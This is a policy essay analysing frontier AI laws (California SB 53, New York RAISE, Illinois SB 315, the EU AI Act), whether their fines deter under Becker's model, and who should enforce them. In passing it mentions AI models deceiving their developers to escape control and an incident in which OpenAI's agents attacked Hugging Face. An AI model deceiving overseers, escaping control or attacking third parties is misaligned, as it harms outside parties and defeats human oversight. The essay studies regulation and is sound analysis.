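In the November elections, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, which gives them control of both from January. Bills that do not pass before then lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported on 29 September that the Senate negotiations had already run into trouble. Senator Maria Cantwell, who may take over Cruz's committee, has her own framework. It would require independent audits before developers release the models it covers, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

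In the House, Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the Frontier Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By the end of November he had not accepted Trahan's changes, and she was considering going ahead without him. Lieu has a better chance of getting attention for his Kill Switch Act because House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post on 18 November. He wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends. On 4 December, CityNews reported that lawmakers still had no clear consensus on the core of a law or on whether it should override state rules.

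Even a united Democratic Party would need four Republican senators to pass a strong law, because ending a filibuster takes 60 votes. Trump has said that existing powers are enough, so he might well veto new rules. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, including 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks such majorities may exist for protecting whistleblowers, reporting incidents and requiring kill switches. None of these measures would require a developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it.

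## Are the penalties in today's frontier AI laws large enough to deter?

While Congress debated its bills, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union passed laws that bind frontier developers and allow fines. A fine deters a developer only if it is large and likely enough to outweigh the gain from breaking the rule.

### Becker's condition

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated an offence as a bet. The offender makes a gain *G* and has a chance *p* of being caught and punished with a penalty *F*. If the offender cares only about the average result, the offence is no longer worthwhile once *pF* is greater than *G*.

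In the running example, a developer saves $100 million a year by skipping the precaution. If the chance of punishment is 20%, the penalty must exceed $500 million. A developer with a one-in-five chance of being caught each year will on average be caught in the fifth year, and by then it has saved $500 million. (Counting the developer's own accident losses, the penalty must exceed $400 million.)

A breach is less likely to be punished than to be noticed. If an authority notices half of all breaches, sues in half of those cases and wins 80% of its lawsuits, it punishes 20% of breaches.

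Becker pointed out that catching offenders costs public money, whereas raising a fine costs almost nothing. A government could therefore save money by employing few inspectors and imposing enormous fines. The argument is weaker when companies cannot pay such fines, and a judge may hesitate to ruin a company over a missed test.

### Four laws

The three state laws are closely related. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) came first. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its text is in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also called SB 315, became law in July. The EU's AI Act covers many uses of AI, but one part applies to general-purpose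 models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | In effect from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
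| New York's RAISE Act | The same | Much the same, but with 72 hours to report incidents; file a statement of ownership and contacts | Attorney general; a new office in the Department of Financial Services handles filings | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The same | Much the same as New York's, plus a yearly independent audit | Attorney general; the state emergency agency handles filings | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
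| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers that offer such models in the EU; extra duties for models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Document the model and its training data; for systemic risk, also test the model, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

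The Illinois penalties are from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), which covers the signed act. European providers whose models were already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

All three states define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human supervision, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

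Governor JB Pritzker defended the Illinois law by arguing that, without guardrails, a few companies could push their costs onto ordinary people, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws as a de facto national standard because the large developers operate in all three states. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, notes that Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

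New York bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers ownership and contact details, and the office has no stated power to reject it because a model is dangerous. A developer that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

### What counts as a breach

Under SB 53, a large developer can owe a penalty for failing to publish or send a required document, making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance, failing to report an incident, or failing "to comply with its own frontier AI framework". These four grounds do not include failing to take a particular precaution. New York and Illinois use nearly the same wording, though Illinois adds failing to hire an auditor.

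So if a developer never promised the $100 million precaution in its framework, it can skip the precaution and owe nothing. California requires the framework to describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and protecting model weights. New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" them. Officials might reject a framework with no useful information on one of these subjects, but neither law sets a minimum level of safety.

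A developer that promised the precaution can also withdraw the promise, but it must publish the changed framework and a justification within 30 days. A developer could therefore remove a pledge to pause, like the one Anthropic dropped in February, from its framework without violating the law.

Larger fines under these laws would therefore, like the threat of lawsuits, give developers a reason to promise little or to use vague words. In an early California dispute over such wording, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods.

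The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical incident involve death, injury or actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape control, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments to the bill limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. OpenAI might therefore have had no duty to report the attack on Hugging Face, which hurt nobody physically, unless its agents' behaviour counted as the fourth kind.

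The state penalties also don't cover every company that has duties under the laws. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must still report critical incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clauses mention only large developers. This leaves out a start-up with billions from investors and almost no sales, even though it could be the least safe developer.

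European law comes closer to requiring the precaution itself. A provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, regardless of what it has promised in its published policy. The Commission can ask a provider to take particular measures or withdraw a model, and can fine it for refusing. It would still have to show that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. It would also have to show that reducing the risk called for this $100 million precaution. A 2025 code of practice, signed by many of the leading developers, gives some guidance on what the duty involves.

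### The fines against the condition

Suppose for a moment that skipping the precaution did break each of these laws. The maximum fines would compare with the $100 million saving as follows:

| Maximum fine | What avoiding it is worth at a 20% chance | Chance of punishment above which it deters |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation: $1 million | $0.2 million | None |
| New York or Illinois, one later violation: $3 million | $0.6 million | None |
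| EU, developer with $8 billion in turnover: $240 million | $48 million | 42% |
| EU, developer with $20 billion in turnover: $600 million | $120 million | 17% |
| EU, company with $400 billion in turnover: $12 billion | $2,400 million | 0.8% |

A state fine for one violation is less than a thirtieth of what it would take to deter the developer, even if the developer is certain to pay it, so hiring more investigators would not help. In the EU, the chance of punishment matters a great deal. If it fell from 20% to 10%, the expected fine for the developer with $20 billion in turnover would be only $60 million, and the developer would skip the precaution.

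One failure could count as several violations, and none of the state laws explains how to count them. Suppose each of the three states proves 20 violations, and every violation after the first is penalized as a later one. California could collect $20 million and the other two $58 million each, for a total of $136 million. If the chance of paying that is 20%, avoiding it is worth about $27 million. The total would exceed $500 million only if each state proved at least 73 violations.

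Earlier versions of these laws had larger penalties, but they were still too small to deter violations. The committee analysis shows that California's maximum started at $10 million. New York's first version allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. If a company has a 20% chance of being fined, the expected cost of even a $30 million fine is $6 million.

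California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have tied fines to the cost of the computing power used in training. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the maximum as 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that took $1 billion of computing, the maximum would be $100 million, then $300 million. The larger fine would be enough to deter if the chance of punishment were above one in three. Such a fine also grows with the size of the model, so it would reach a well-funded start-up with no sales.

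If the chance of being fined is 20%, the European fine is large enough to deter only companies with more than about $16.7 billion in turnover. A developer with no turnover could owe at most €15 million, so its expected fine is at most €3 million. These figures assume the maximum fine, but the European Commission has to consider how serious a breach was and how long it lasted. If it imposed half the maximum on a developer with $20 billion in turnover, skipping the precaution would again cost less than taking it.

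A $1 million fine may be enough to deter violations of some duties under the state laws. Anyone can see whether a company has posted a framework on its website, so the chance of detection is close to 100%, and writing one might cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Deterrence is less certain for Illinois's audit requirement. If an audit cost $2 million, a developer that skipped it in the first year could pay the $1 million fine and still save money. If it skipped the audit again in the second year, the fine could be $3 million.

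### What exposure costs besides the fine

Defenders of these laws can reply that a developer has more to lose from being caught than the fine. Becker's *F* includes everything an offender loses by being caught. If exposure cost a developer $500 million in lost customers and investment, the size of California's fine would hardly matter. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* warns the firm's clients that a breach could also lose them the goodwill of AI users.

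Research on other industries suggests that how much reputation a company loses depends on who it harmed. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied companies that American authorities had punished for misstating their accounts. The damage to their reputations was more than seven times as large as all their legal penalties combined. By contrast, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* that polluters' share prices fell only by about as much as the legal penalties, so there was little sign of a further loss of reputation.

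This is probably because investors and customers have more reason to avoid a company that might cheat them than one that harms strangers. AI could be different, because a catastrophe would frighten customers too. Still, I would not count on reputational losses to make up the $499 million shortfall.

Lawsuits are a better answer to low fines when the company can pay for the harm. All three states leave other legal remedies in place, so a published framework, like a developer's other promises, could help an injured person prove negligence. Investors could also sue over false statements about safety. Both kinds of lawsuit would make the framework more useful than it would be with the fine alone. After a catastrophe, though, lawsuits still face the problems that the case is hard to prove and the company's assets are limited.

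Concern for reputation can also lead a developer to hide bad news. Suppose that admitting to an incident would cost a developer $200 million in sales. If it stays silent, it has a 20% chance of being exposed and facing the same loss plus a $1 million fine, for an expected cost of about $40 million. Silence is cheaper unless exposure would cost more than $1 billion.

The states reduce this problem by keeping incident reports out of public records. A developer can then tell officials about a fault without alarming its customers, much as nuclear operators could be frank with INPO. But this also prevents customers and investors from reacting to the reports. California's emergency office will publish only anonymised totals, and the state's attorney general will do the same for reports from employees. The frameworks and the reports on new models are public, but they can omit trade secrets and details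 that might endanger security. A developer's reputation therefore depends mainly on what it chooses to publish about its plans, and much less on what goes wrong.

### The enforcement record

As far as the public record shows, nobody had paid a penalty under any of these four laws by early December 2026. The New York and Illinois laws could not yet have led to one, because they take effect in January 2027. California's law had been in force for eleven months, and no court case is known to have followed the Midas Project's complaint. The European Commission had been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

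The Commission would normally begin by asking a company for documents or information. It does not have to announce these requests, so outsiders may not know how many it has sent. Under *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (ai-act-law.eu), it can fine a company just for ignoring a request, giving a misleading answer or refusing access to its model.

Fines may take years to impose. Under the Digital Services Act, an EU law for online platforms, the European Commission opened a formal case against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025. At the same pace, a case opened in August 2026 would end in the second half of 2028, after developers had released several more generations of models.

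The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into the leading developers had produced no known penalty either. The inquiry does not rest on a frontier AI law. The FTC polices unfair and deceptive business practices in general, which can include false claims about safety. It usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can obtain an order and seek fines if the company breaks it. Those fines can be very large. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating a 2012 privacy order. An order binding a developer to specific safety measures could therefore deter far better than any state's frontier law, but only after the FTC had won or settled a first case.

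State attorneys general have also used older laws against AI companies. In January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general sued the companion chatbot maker Character.AI over harm to children. Such cases protect the people who use a company's products more than those who don't.

The staff and money behind these laws vary as much as the fines:

- **California** relies on its existing emergency office and attorney general. SB 53 charges developers no fee to pay for enforcement and creates no corps of inspectors, so officials depend heavily on developers' own reports and on employees who come forward.
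- **New York** is setting up a dedicated office that can write further reporting rules, and large developers will share its costs.
- **Illinois** will also charge them for the cost of administering its act, and the yearly audits should reveal some breaches that officials would miss.
- **The European Commission** has sole power over general-purpose models and acts through its AI Office. Independent scientists can alert the office to a dangerous model, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11*. The office had a little over 125 staff in 2025, some of whom work on promoting AI.

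New York and Illinois charge developers to fund their new offices, so the offices need not compete with schools and hospitals for tax money. They may still be unable to hire people who understand frontier models, because developers pay far more than a state can.

An authority with few staff can sometimes achieve a lot by making an example of one company. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills. After a regulator fined one mill, violations across the state fell by about two-thirds the following year. Mills that had not been fined cleaned up almost as much as the one that had, evidently because they had revised their estimate of *p*. Regulators have not yet made such an example of a frontier developer.

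The first official figures will come from California, where the emergency office and the attorney general must report every year from January 2027. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

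## Who should check and prosecute: agencies, private plaintiffs or licensed auditors?

In California, New York and Illinois, the attorney general is responsible for suing developers that break the state's frontier AI law. If the attorney general lacks staff or doesn't want to upset an important local industry, a breach can go unpunished even when it is widely known. A legislature could let others enforce the same law, and economists have debated the likely effects of this since the 1970s.

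### Letting enforcers keep the fine

*Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) addresses a weakness of officials on fixed salaries. An inspector who discovers a breach that carries a $500 million fine earns nothing extra by reporting it, but the developer would pay a great deal for silence. Even without a bribe, the prospect of a well-paid job at the company may be enough. The paper suggests paying officials so well that dismissal would hurt, or letting anyone enforce the law and keep the fine. A private enforcer who could win $500 million has no reason to drop the case for much less, so settling early would save the developer very little.

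In *The Private Enforcement of Law*, Landes and Posner (1975) found a problem with private enforcement. A government can make up for rare detection with a higher fine, as Becker had noted. But private enforcers receive the fine as their pay, so raising it attracts more of them, and detection is no longer rare.

Suppose a developer has skipped the $100 million precaution. Each team that investigates spends $10 million and has a one-in-ten chance of proving the breach, whatever the other teams find. Teams that succeed share the fine, and new teams join as long as they expect to cover their costs.

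| Who enforces | Fine | Teams | Chance of punishment | Expected fine | Cost of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agency with one team | $1,010 million | 1 | 10% | $101 million | $10 million |
| Anyone, for the same fine | $1,010 million | 100 | Almost 100% | $1,010 million | $1,000 million |
| Anyone, for a smaller fine | $155 million | 10 | 65% | $101 million | $100 million |

In the second row, a hundred teams together spend $1 billion to prove what one team might have proved for $10 million. Cutting the fine to $155 million brings the expected fine back to $101 million, but enforcement still costs ten times what the agency would spend. Other figures would give a similar result, because teams keep joining until their total spending roughly equals the fine they expect to win.

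The agency has an advantage only if the developer can pay $1,010 million. A start-up with $200 million could not, so only frequent detection would deter it, and private enforcers would detect violations more often. A government can also charge the high fine but give the enforcer only part of it. If the winning team received $102 million, a single team could expect a small profit, while two teams could each expect a loss.

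In *Private versus Public Enforcement of Fines*, Polinsky (1980) pointed out the opposite danger. Private enforcers stop looking for violations when the fines no longer cover their costs, whereas an agency can run at a loss. If a safety rule worked perfectly, nobody would break it and private enforcers would have no fines to collect. They would close down, and a developer could then skip the precaution with little fear of being caught.

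### What attorneys general, plaintiffs and employees know

An attorney general sees what developers are required to report and can demand more information once an investigation begins. Any fine goes to the state, so the attorney general's personal reward for bringing a case is mostly publicity. This favours a case about a chatbot that harmed a child over one about a skipped test that voters haven't heard of. The attorney general also risks little by dropping a case, since nobody else can bring it.

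Landes and Posner saw some value in this freedom. Almost any rule forbids some harmless conduct. If a company posts its safety framework a day late, an agency can ignore it, but a private enforcer who profits from each case would sue. An agency can also keep dangerous details secret, such as how a model helped design a pathogen.

American environmental law gives ordinary people a larger part in enforcement. Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, residents can sue a factory that discharges more than its permit allows, without showing that the extra pollution made anyone ill. They need some personal connection to the water. They must also give 60 days' notice, and cannot sue if the government is already pursuing the case diligently. Any fine goes to the Treasury, but a winning plaintiff can recover legal fees. This attracts people who care about the water and lawyers who expect to win, without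 encouraging people to sue just to collect the fine.

These suits are practical because factories must measure their discharges and the reports are public. A plaintiff can often prove a breach by comparing the reported figures with the permit. In AI, the Midas Project could compare OpenAI's conduct with its published framework, but an outsider is unlikely to discover that a company skipped an internal test. The states also keep incident reports confidential.

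California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, requires businesses to warn people about chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects. Anyone can sue over a missing warning and keep a quarter of the penalty. Private enforcers send thousands of notices a year, and most of the settlement money usually goes to lawyers' fees. Many suits are over missing warnings because these are easy to prove. If SB 53 allowed similar suits, many would probably concern late or badly worded documents for the same reason.

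Federal courts would reject many such suits anyway, because a plaintiff needs a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for a list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court allowed only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to third parties to recover damages for the errors. Someone who fears a future AI catastrophe is more like the other 6,332. State courts follow their own rules on who can sue, and some are less strict, so a state legislature could create a right to sue there.

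A developer's employees are the people most likely to know about a skipped precaution. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main financial regulator, exposed 7%. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government pays whistleblowers a share of what it recovers from companies that overcharge it, compared with 14% where no such reward was available.

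The SEC now also rewards people whose information leads to penalties above $1 million. They receive 10% to 30% of the money collected, and one award in 2023 was $279 million. In California, SB 53 requires certain AI developers to protect employees who report serious risks, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, but the state offers those employees no reward.

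An SEC-style whistleblower reward would change little while the fines stay so low. Even 30% of a $1 million fine is $300,000, and a senior engineer may hold company shares worth millions. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. A percentage reward also gives employees a reason to wait while the breach, and therefore the fine, gets bigger. A large fixed reward for early reports would be safer for dangers that could become catastrophic.

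### Regulators that developers must hire

An employee can report that a developer skipped a test, but somebody still has to decide which tests are worth requiring. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that governments lack the technical skill to do this and that industry bodies lack the democratic authority. They propose a new kind of company between the two. (Gillian Hadfield is one of the authors of the 2019 paper on cooperation between developers. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which the scheme would regulate.)

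The government decides what result it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents for self-driving cars. It then licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Every company in the industry must hire one of these regulators, but can choose which one and switch later. Each regulator writes the detailed requirements for its clients, monitors them and can fine them with the government's authorisation. The government audits the regulators and can suspend or revoke their licences.

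Hadfield and Clark want licensed regulators to compete because competition would attract investment in better methods of checking. A regulator of self-driving cars, for example, might use machine learning to spot risky behaviour in the cars' data before a crash. Hadfield and Clark do not think government engineers would have the incentive or support to invent such tools. Regulators would compete on price and efficiency but not on safety, since each must deliver the same safety result to keep its licence.

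They use biological weapons as an example. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed "red-teaming" company, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. A group of experts would license these companies under a general principle. A company's tests must justify high confidence that a model does not make it easier for terrorists to produce certain toxins, even when skilled attackers try to get round its safeguards. The experts would judge what counts as high confidence and make the criteria more exact as they learned.

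A private regulator could know far more than an attorney general, because it could demand access to its clients' systems as a condition of the contract. But its income comes from the companies it may have to punish. It could lose a client to a competitor by fining it, but it would lose all its clients if the government revoked its licence. So the scheme works only if the government can tell a strict regulator from a lax one and is willing to revoke the lax one's licence.

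Accident records would not help the government much in judging how well a regulator prevents catastrophes. In the running example, a regulator that makes its one client take the precaution has a 90% chance of going ten years without an accident, and a regulator that lets the client skip it still has an 82% chance. The government would have to judge the regulators' tests instead, as in the biological weapons example, and this takes some of the expertise that the scheme was meant to find elsewhere. But it would need fewer experts than an agency that tested every model, because they would assess only a few regulators' methods.

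The market would also be small. Hadfield and Clark say each field needs enough business to support several regulators, and that the government may have to limit each regulator's market share. With five frontier developers, three regulators would have one or two clients each. A regulator with only one client would find it very hard to be strict with that client.

### Certificates in exchange for legal protection

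*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) borrows much of this plan but makes it voluntary. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards, certify developers that meet them and audit those developers once a year. A certified developer could not be sued in tort for harm that others caused by misusing its models. It would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would also stay liable for harm from its own use of a model, so the protection would not have covered OpenAI when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

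Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and he thinks that making AI developers pay for every misuse of a general technology would be as unreasonable as allowing such suits. He adds that many of the industries with this protection are heavily regulated. The comparison is weaker for the most serious misuses, because a model that explains how to make a pathogen may supply the skill a criminal lacked, while a phone company only carries the criminal's voice.

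The offer could attract developers. Suppose that all accidents in the running example came from customers' misuse, that strict liability applied and that the developer could pay the damages. Without a certificate, a careful developer would spend $100 million on the precaution and expect to pay $500 million a year in damages. With a certificate, it would pay only for the precaution and the certifier's fee.

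Ball's offer would persuade even the developer with $8 billion to take the precaution, which strict liability alone does not. Without the precaution, that developer expects to lose $160 million a year in damages, so it would rather spend $100 million on the precaution and be certified. But victims of misuse would lose their claim against the only party likely to be able to pay. And if courts apply negligence, as they probably will, a careful developer owes little anyway, so the certificate would mainly give it certainty about its liability.

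The usual criticism is that developers will choose the most lenient certifier. A certifier that did not require the precaution would save its clients another $100 million a year. Ball's answer is to let the commission revoke a certifier's licence if a developer it supervised badly causes a major harm. The certifier's other clients would then lose their protection too, which gives developers a reason to avoid a certifier known to be lax.

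That reason is stronger the more the clients would lose. If all five developers used the lax certifier, the chance that at least one of them had an accident in a given year would be 9.6%. Suppose the commission always revoked the licence, and each client then faced $500 million of extra liability before it found a new certifier. Each client's expected cost would be $48 million a year, less than the $100 million it saves. This threat alone would make a strict certifier the better choice only if losing the lax one cost each client more than about $1 billion.

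A commission may also be reluctant to revoke a certifier's licence if every leading developer uses that certifier, because doing so would expose the whole industry to lawsuits at once. The exception for gross negligence may deter developers better, because it can remove the protection from only the company that caused the harm. But that company would present its certificate as evidence that it had been careful.

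### What California enacted

California considered a plan much like Ball's. Under an early version of SB 813, the attorney general would have designated private bodies for three-year terms, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB813*. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* suggests that certification might have protected developers in lawsuits. By January 2026 the bill provided for a state commission instead. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, an organisation where Ball had been a fellow, as the bill's source. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed a version in which the commission would write a minimum standard and an advanced one.

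Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker bill on 9 September 2026, together with AB 1405, a law on auditors. The final texts, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), contain neither a commission nor a shield against lawsuits:

| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Auditors that want the state to designate them as "independent verification organizations" | Anyone who sells or conducts an AI audit needed for compliance with state law |
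| Is it compulsory? | No | Yes: auditors must register from 1 January 2029 |
| Independence from the client | The state must consider whether auditors refuse fees that depend on the result and stay free of the client's control | Auditors may not check their own work, or seek a job with the client during the audit |
| Who receives what | The state gets a yearly report on the auditor's methods and funding | The client gets the audit report |
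| Sanction | Loss of the designation | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general |

Neither law requires a developer to have an audit. Under SB 813, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, so it now counts only as evidence and no longer gives the developer the protection in the early draft. That evidence could also help the victim, because AB 1405 requires the report to describe each deficiency, including any the developer then fails to repair. A developer that expects an audit to find serious problems therefore has a good reason not to order one.

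On 18 September Newsom issued an executive order to speed up the work. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) reports that the state must publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and open the register of auditors that year. Newsom also asked experts in the order to advise, by 16 November, on placing verification organisations inside frontier developers and having them check safety frameworks. This would be California's version of the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen for themselves.

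OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they would give California its own auditing system before national and international standards were ready, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Demand for auditors may grow quickly. Illinois's mandatory audits begin in 2028, and the policy analyst Justine Gluck predicts in MLex (2026) that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit".

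Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the state could not expect the industry to "grade its own homework". Under both laws, however, a developer that wants an audit chooses and pays the auditor.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on whether this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories that could pollute heavily had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution board. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the board to test a different arrangement, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

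The researchers divided 473 factories at random into two groups. In one group, 240 factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of these factories. In the second year, auditors in this group also earned more if their readings were accurate.

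Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that they had invented them. Auditors in the reformed group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Some auditors worked in both groups and were more honest in the reformed one, so hiring better people does not fully explain the difference.

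Emissions from factories in the reformed group also fell by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with the other group, mostly because the worst polluters cut theirs. The experiment changed how auditors were selected, paid and checked all at once, so it cannot show how much each change contributed.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same researchers, reported that more than doubling government inspections at randomly chosen Gujarat factories did not significantly reduce average emissions. Officials were already using their judgement to visit the worst polluters, and the extra inspections went mostly to factories that polluted less. This supports Landes and Posner's case for leaving an agency some discretion over where to look.

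California's rules against biased auditing would not have solved Gujarat's main problem, because a client could still replace an auditor who reported honestly. To remove that pressure on auditors, the state would have to choose them and pay them from a fund. Illinois could add audit fees to the charges it already plans for large developers. If five developers each had a $2 million audit every year, and a second team repeated one of the five, the total would be $12 million a year.

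Random assignment would be harder in AI because so few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If a state had only four qualified auditors, and all of them depended on the same developers for access and other work, choosing among them by lottery would not make them very independent. Rechecking test results could be easier than in Gujarat, since a second team can test an identical copy of a model, whereas a chimney's smoke changes from day to day. But it is much harder to recheck an auditor's opinion that a developer's precautions are adequate.

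Gujarat's pollution board also received the auditors' reports and could close a factory or have its electricity cut off. Under AB 1405, the report goes to the developer, and no official has to see it. Even if the attorney general saw it, skipping the $100 million precaution would not by itself violate SB 53.

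## Who enforces the norm when the risk crosses borders?

Gujarat's pollution board could have a factory's electricity cut off, but no international body has comparable power over a state that lets its AI developers skip safety tests. A law in California or Brussels does not bind a developer that works and sells only in China, yet an accident there could harm people anywhere. States are therefore in much the same position as developers within one country, since each bears the full burden of its own strictness but shares the benefit with everyone else.

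### Treaties that members want to stay in

States can promise each other to be strict, but nobody can force a state to sign a treaty, and members can usually withdraw. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) starts from the fact that no third party can enforce such a treaty. The treaty lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that each member does better by staying than by leaving.

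Suppose ten states each have one developer like the one in the running example. A law requiring the precaution costs a state $100 million a year and prevents $500 million of expected harm. Each of the ten states would bear $45 million of that harm, and countries without a frontier developer would bear the remaining $50 million. No state passes the law alone, because it would pay $100 million to avoid $45 million of harm to itself.

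If all ten states pass the law, each pays $100 million and gains $450 million. But a state that then leaves still gets $405 million from the other nine and pays nothing, which makes it $55 million better off. Nobody would believe a threat by the other nine to repeal their own laws in response, since each would give up a net gain of $305 million to punish one state for leaving.

The threat to stop if a member leaves is believable only when the treaty has three members. Each member then gains $35 million. If one left, the other two would lose $10 million a year by carrying on, so they would stop, and the member that left would lose its $35 million.

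A weaker treaty can keep everyone. Suppose members also warn one another about AI incidents, and the warnings are worth $6 million a year to each of them. Losing the warnings is too small a penalty to hold a fourth state in the strict treaty. But if the law is only a tenth as demanding, it costs $10 million and prevents $50 million of harm. A state then gains just $5.5 million by leaving, which is less than the warnings are worth, so all ten stay. Leaving aside the warnings, the results are:

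| Treaty | States that stay | Net gain to the world each year |
|---|---|---|
| Strict law, if nobody left | 10 | $4,000 million |
| Strict law | 3 | $1,200 million |
| Law a tenth as strict | 10 | $400 million |

This is why such treaties tend to require either a lot from a few countries or a little from many. Barrett found that they can do little good when many countries share a resource. This is less of a problem for AI because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, so a strict treaty between those two would cover most of the danger of accidents. It would do less about a weakest-link risk, such as access to a model that helps with biological weapons, where one country outside the treaty may be enough to undo its protection.

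### Montreal and Kyoto

In the example, all ten states would stay in the strict treaty if leaving cost them more than $55 million. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 created this kind of penalty. Its members agreed to cut their use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. They also agreed to stop buying these chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop selling to them. A country that stayed out could keep making CFCs, but it had fewer countries to trade them with as more joined the treaty.

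The treaty took effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it, so the first to sign did not risk cutting their use alone. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply. From 1990, a fund paid for by richer members covered their additional costs, and China and India joined soon afterwards. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified the protocol, and production of the chemicals it first covered has almost ended.

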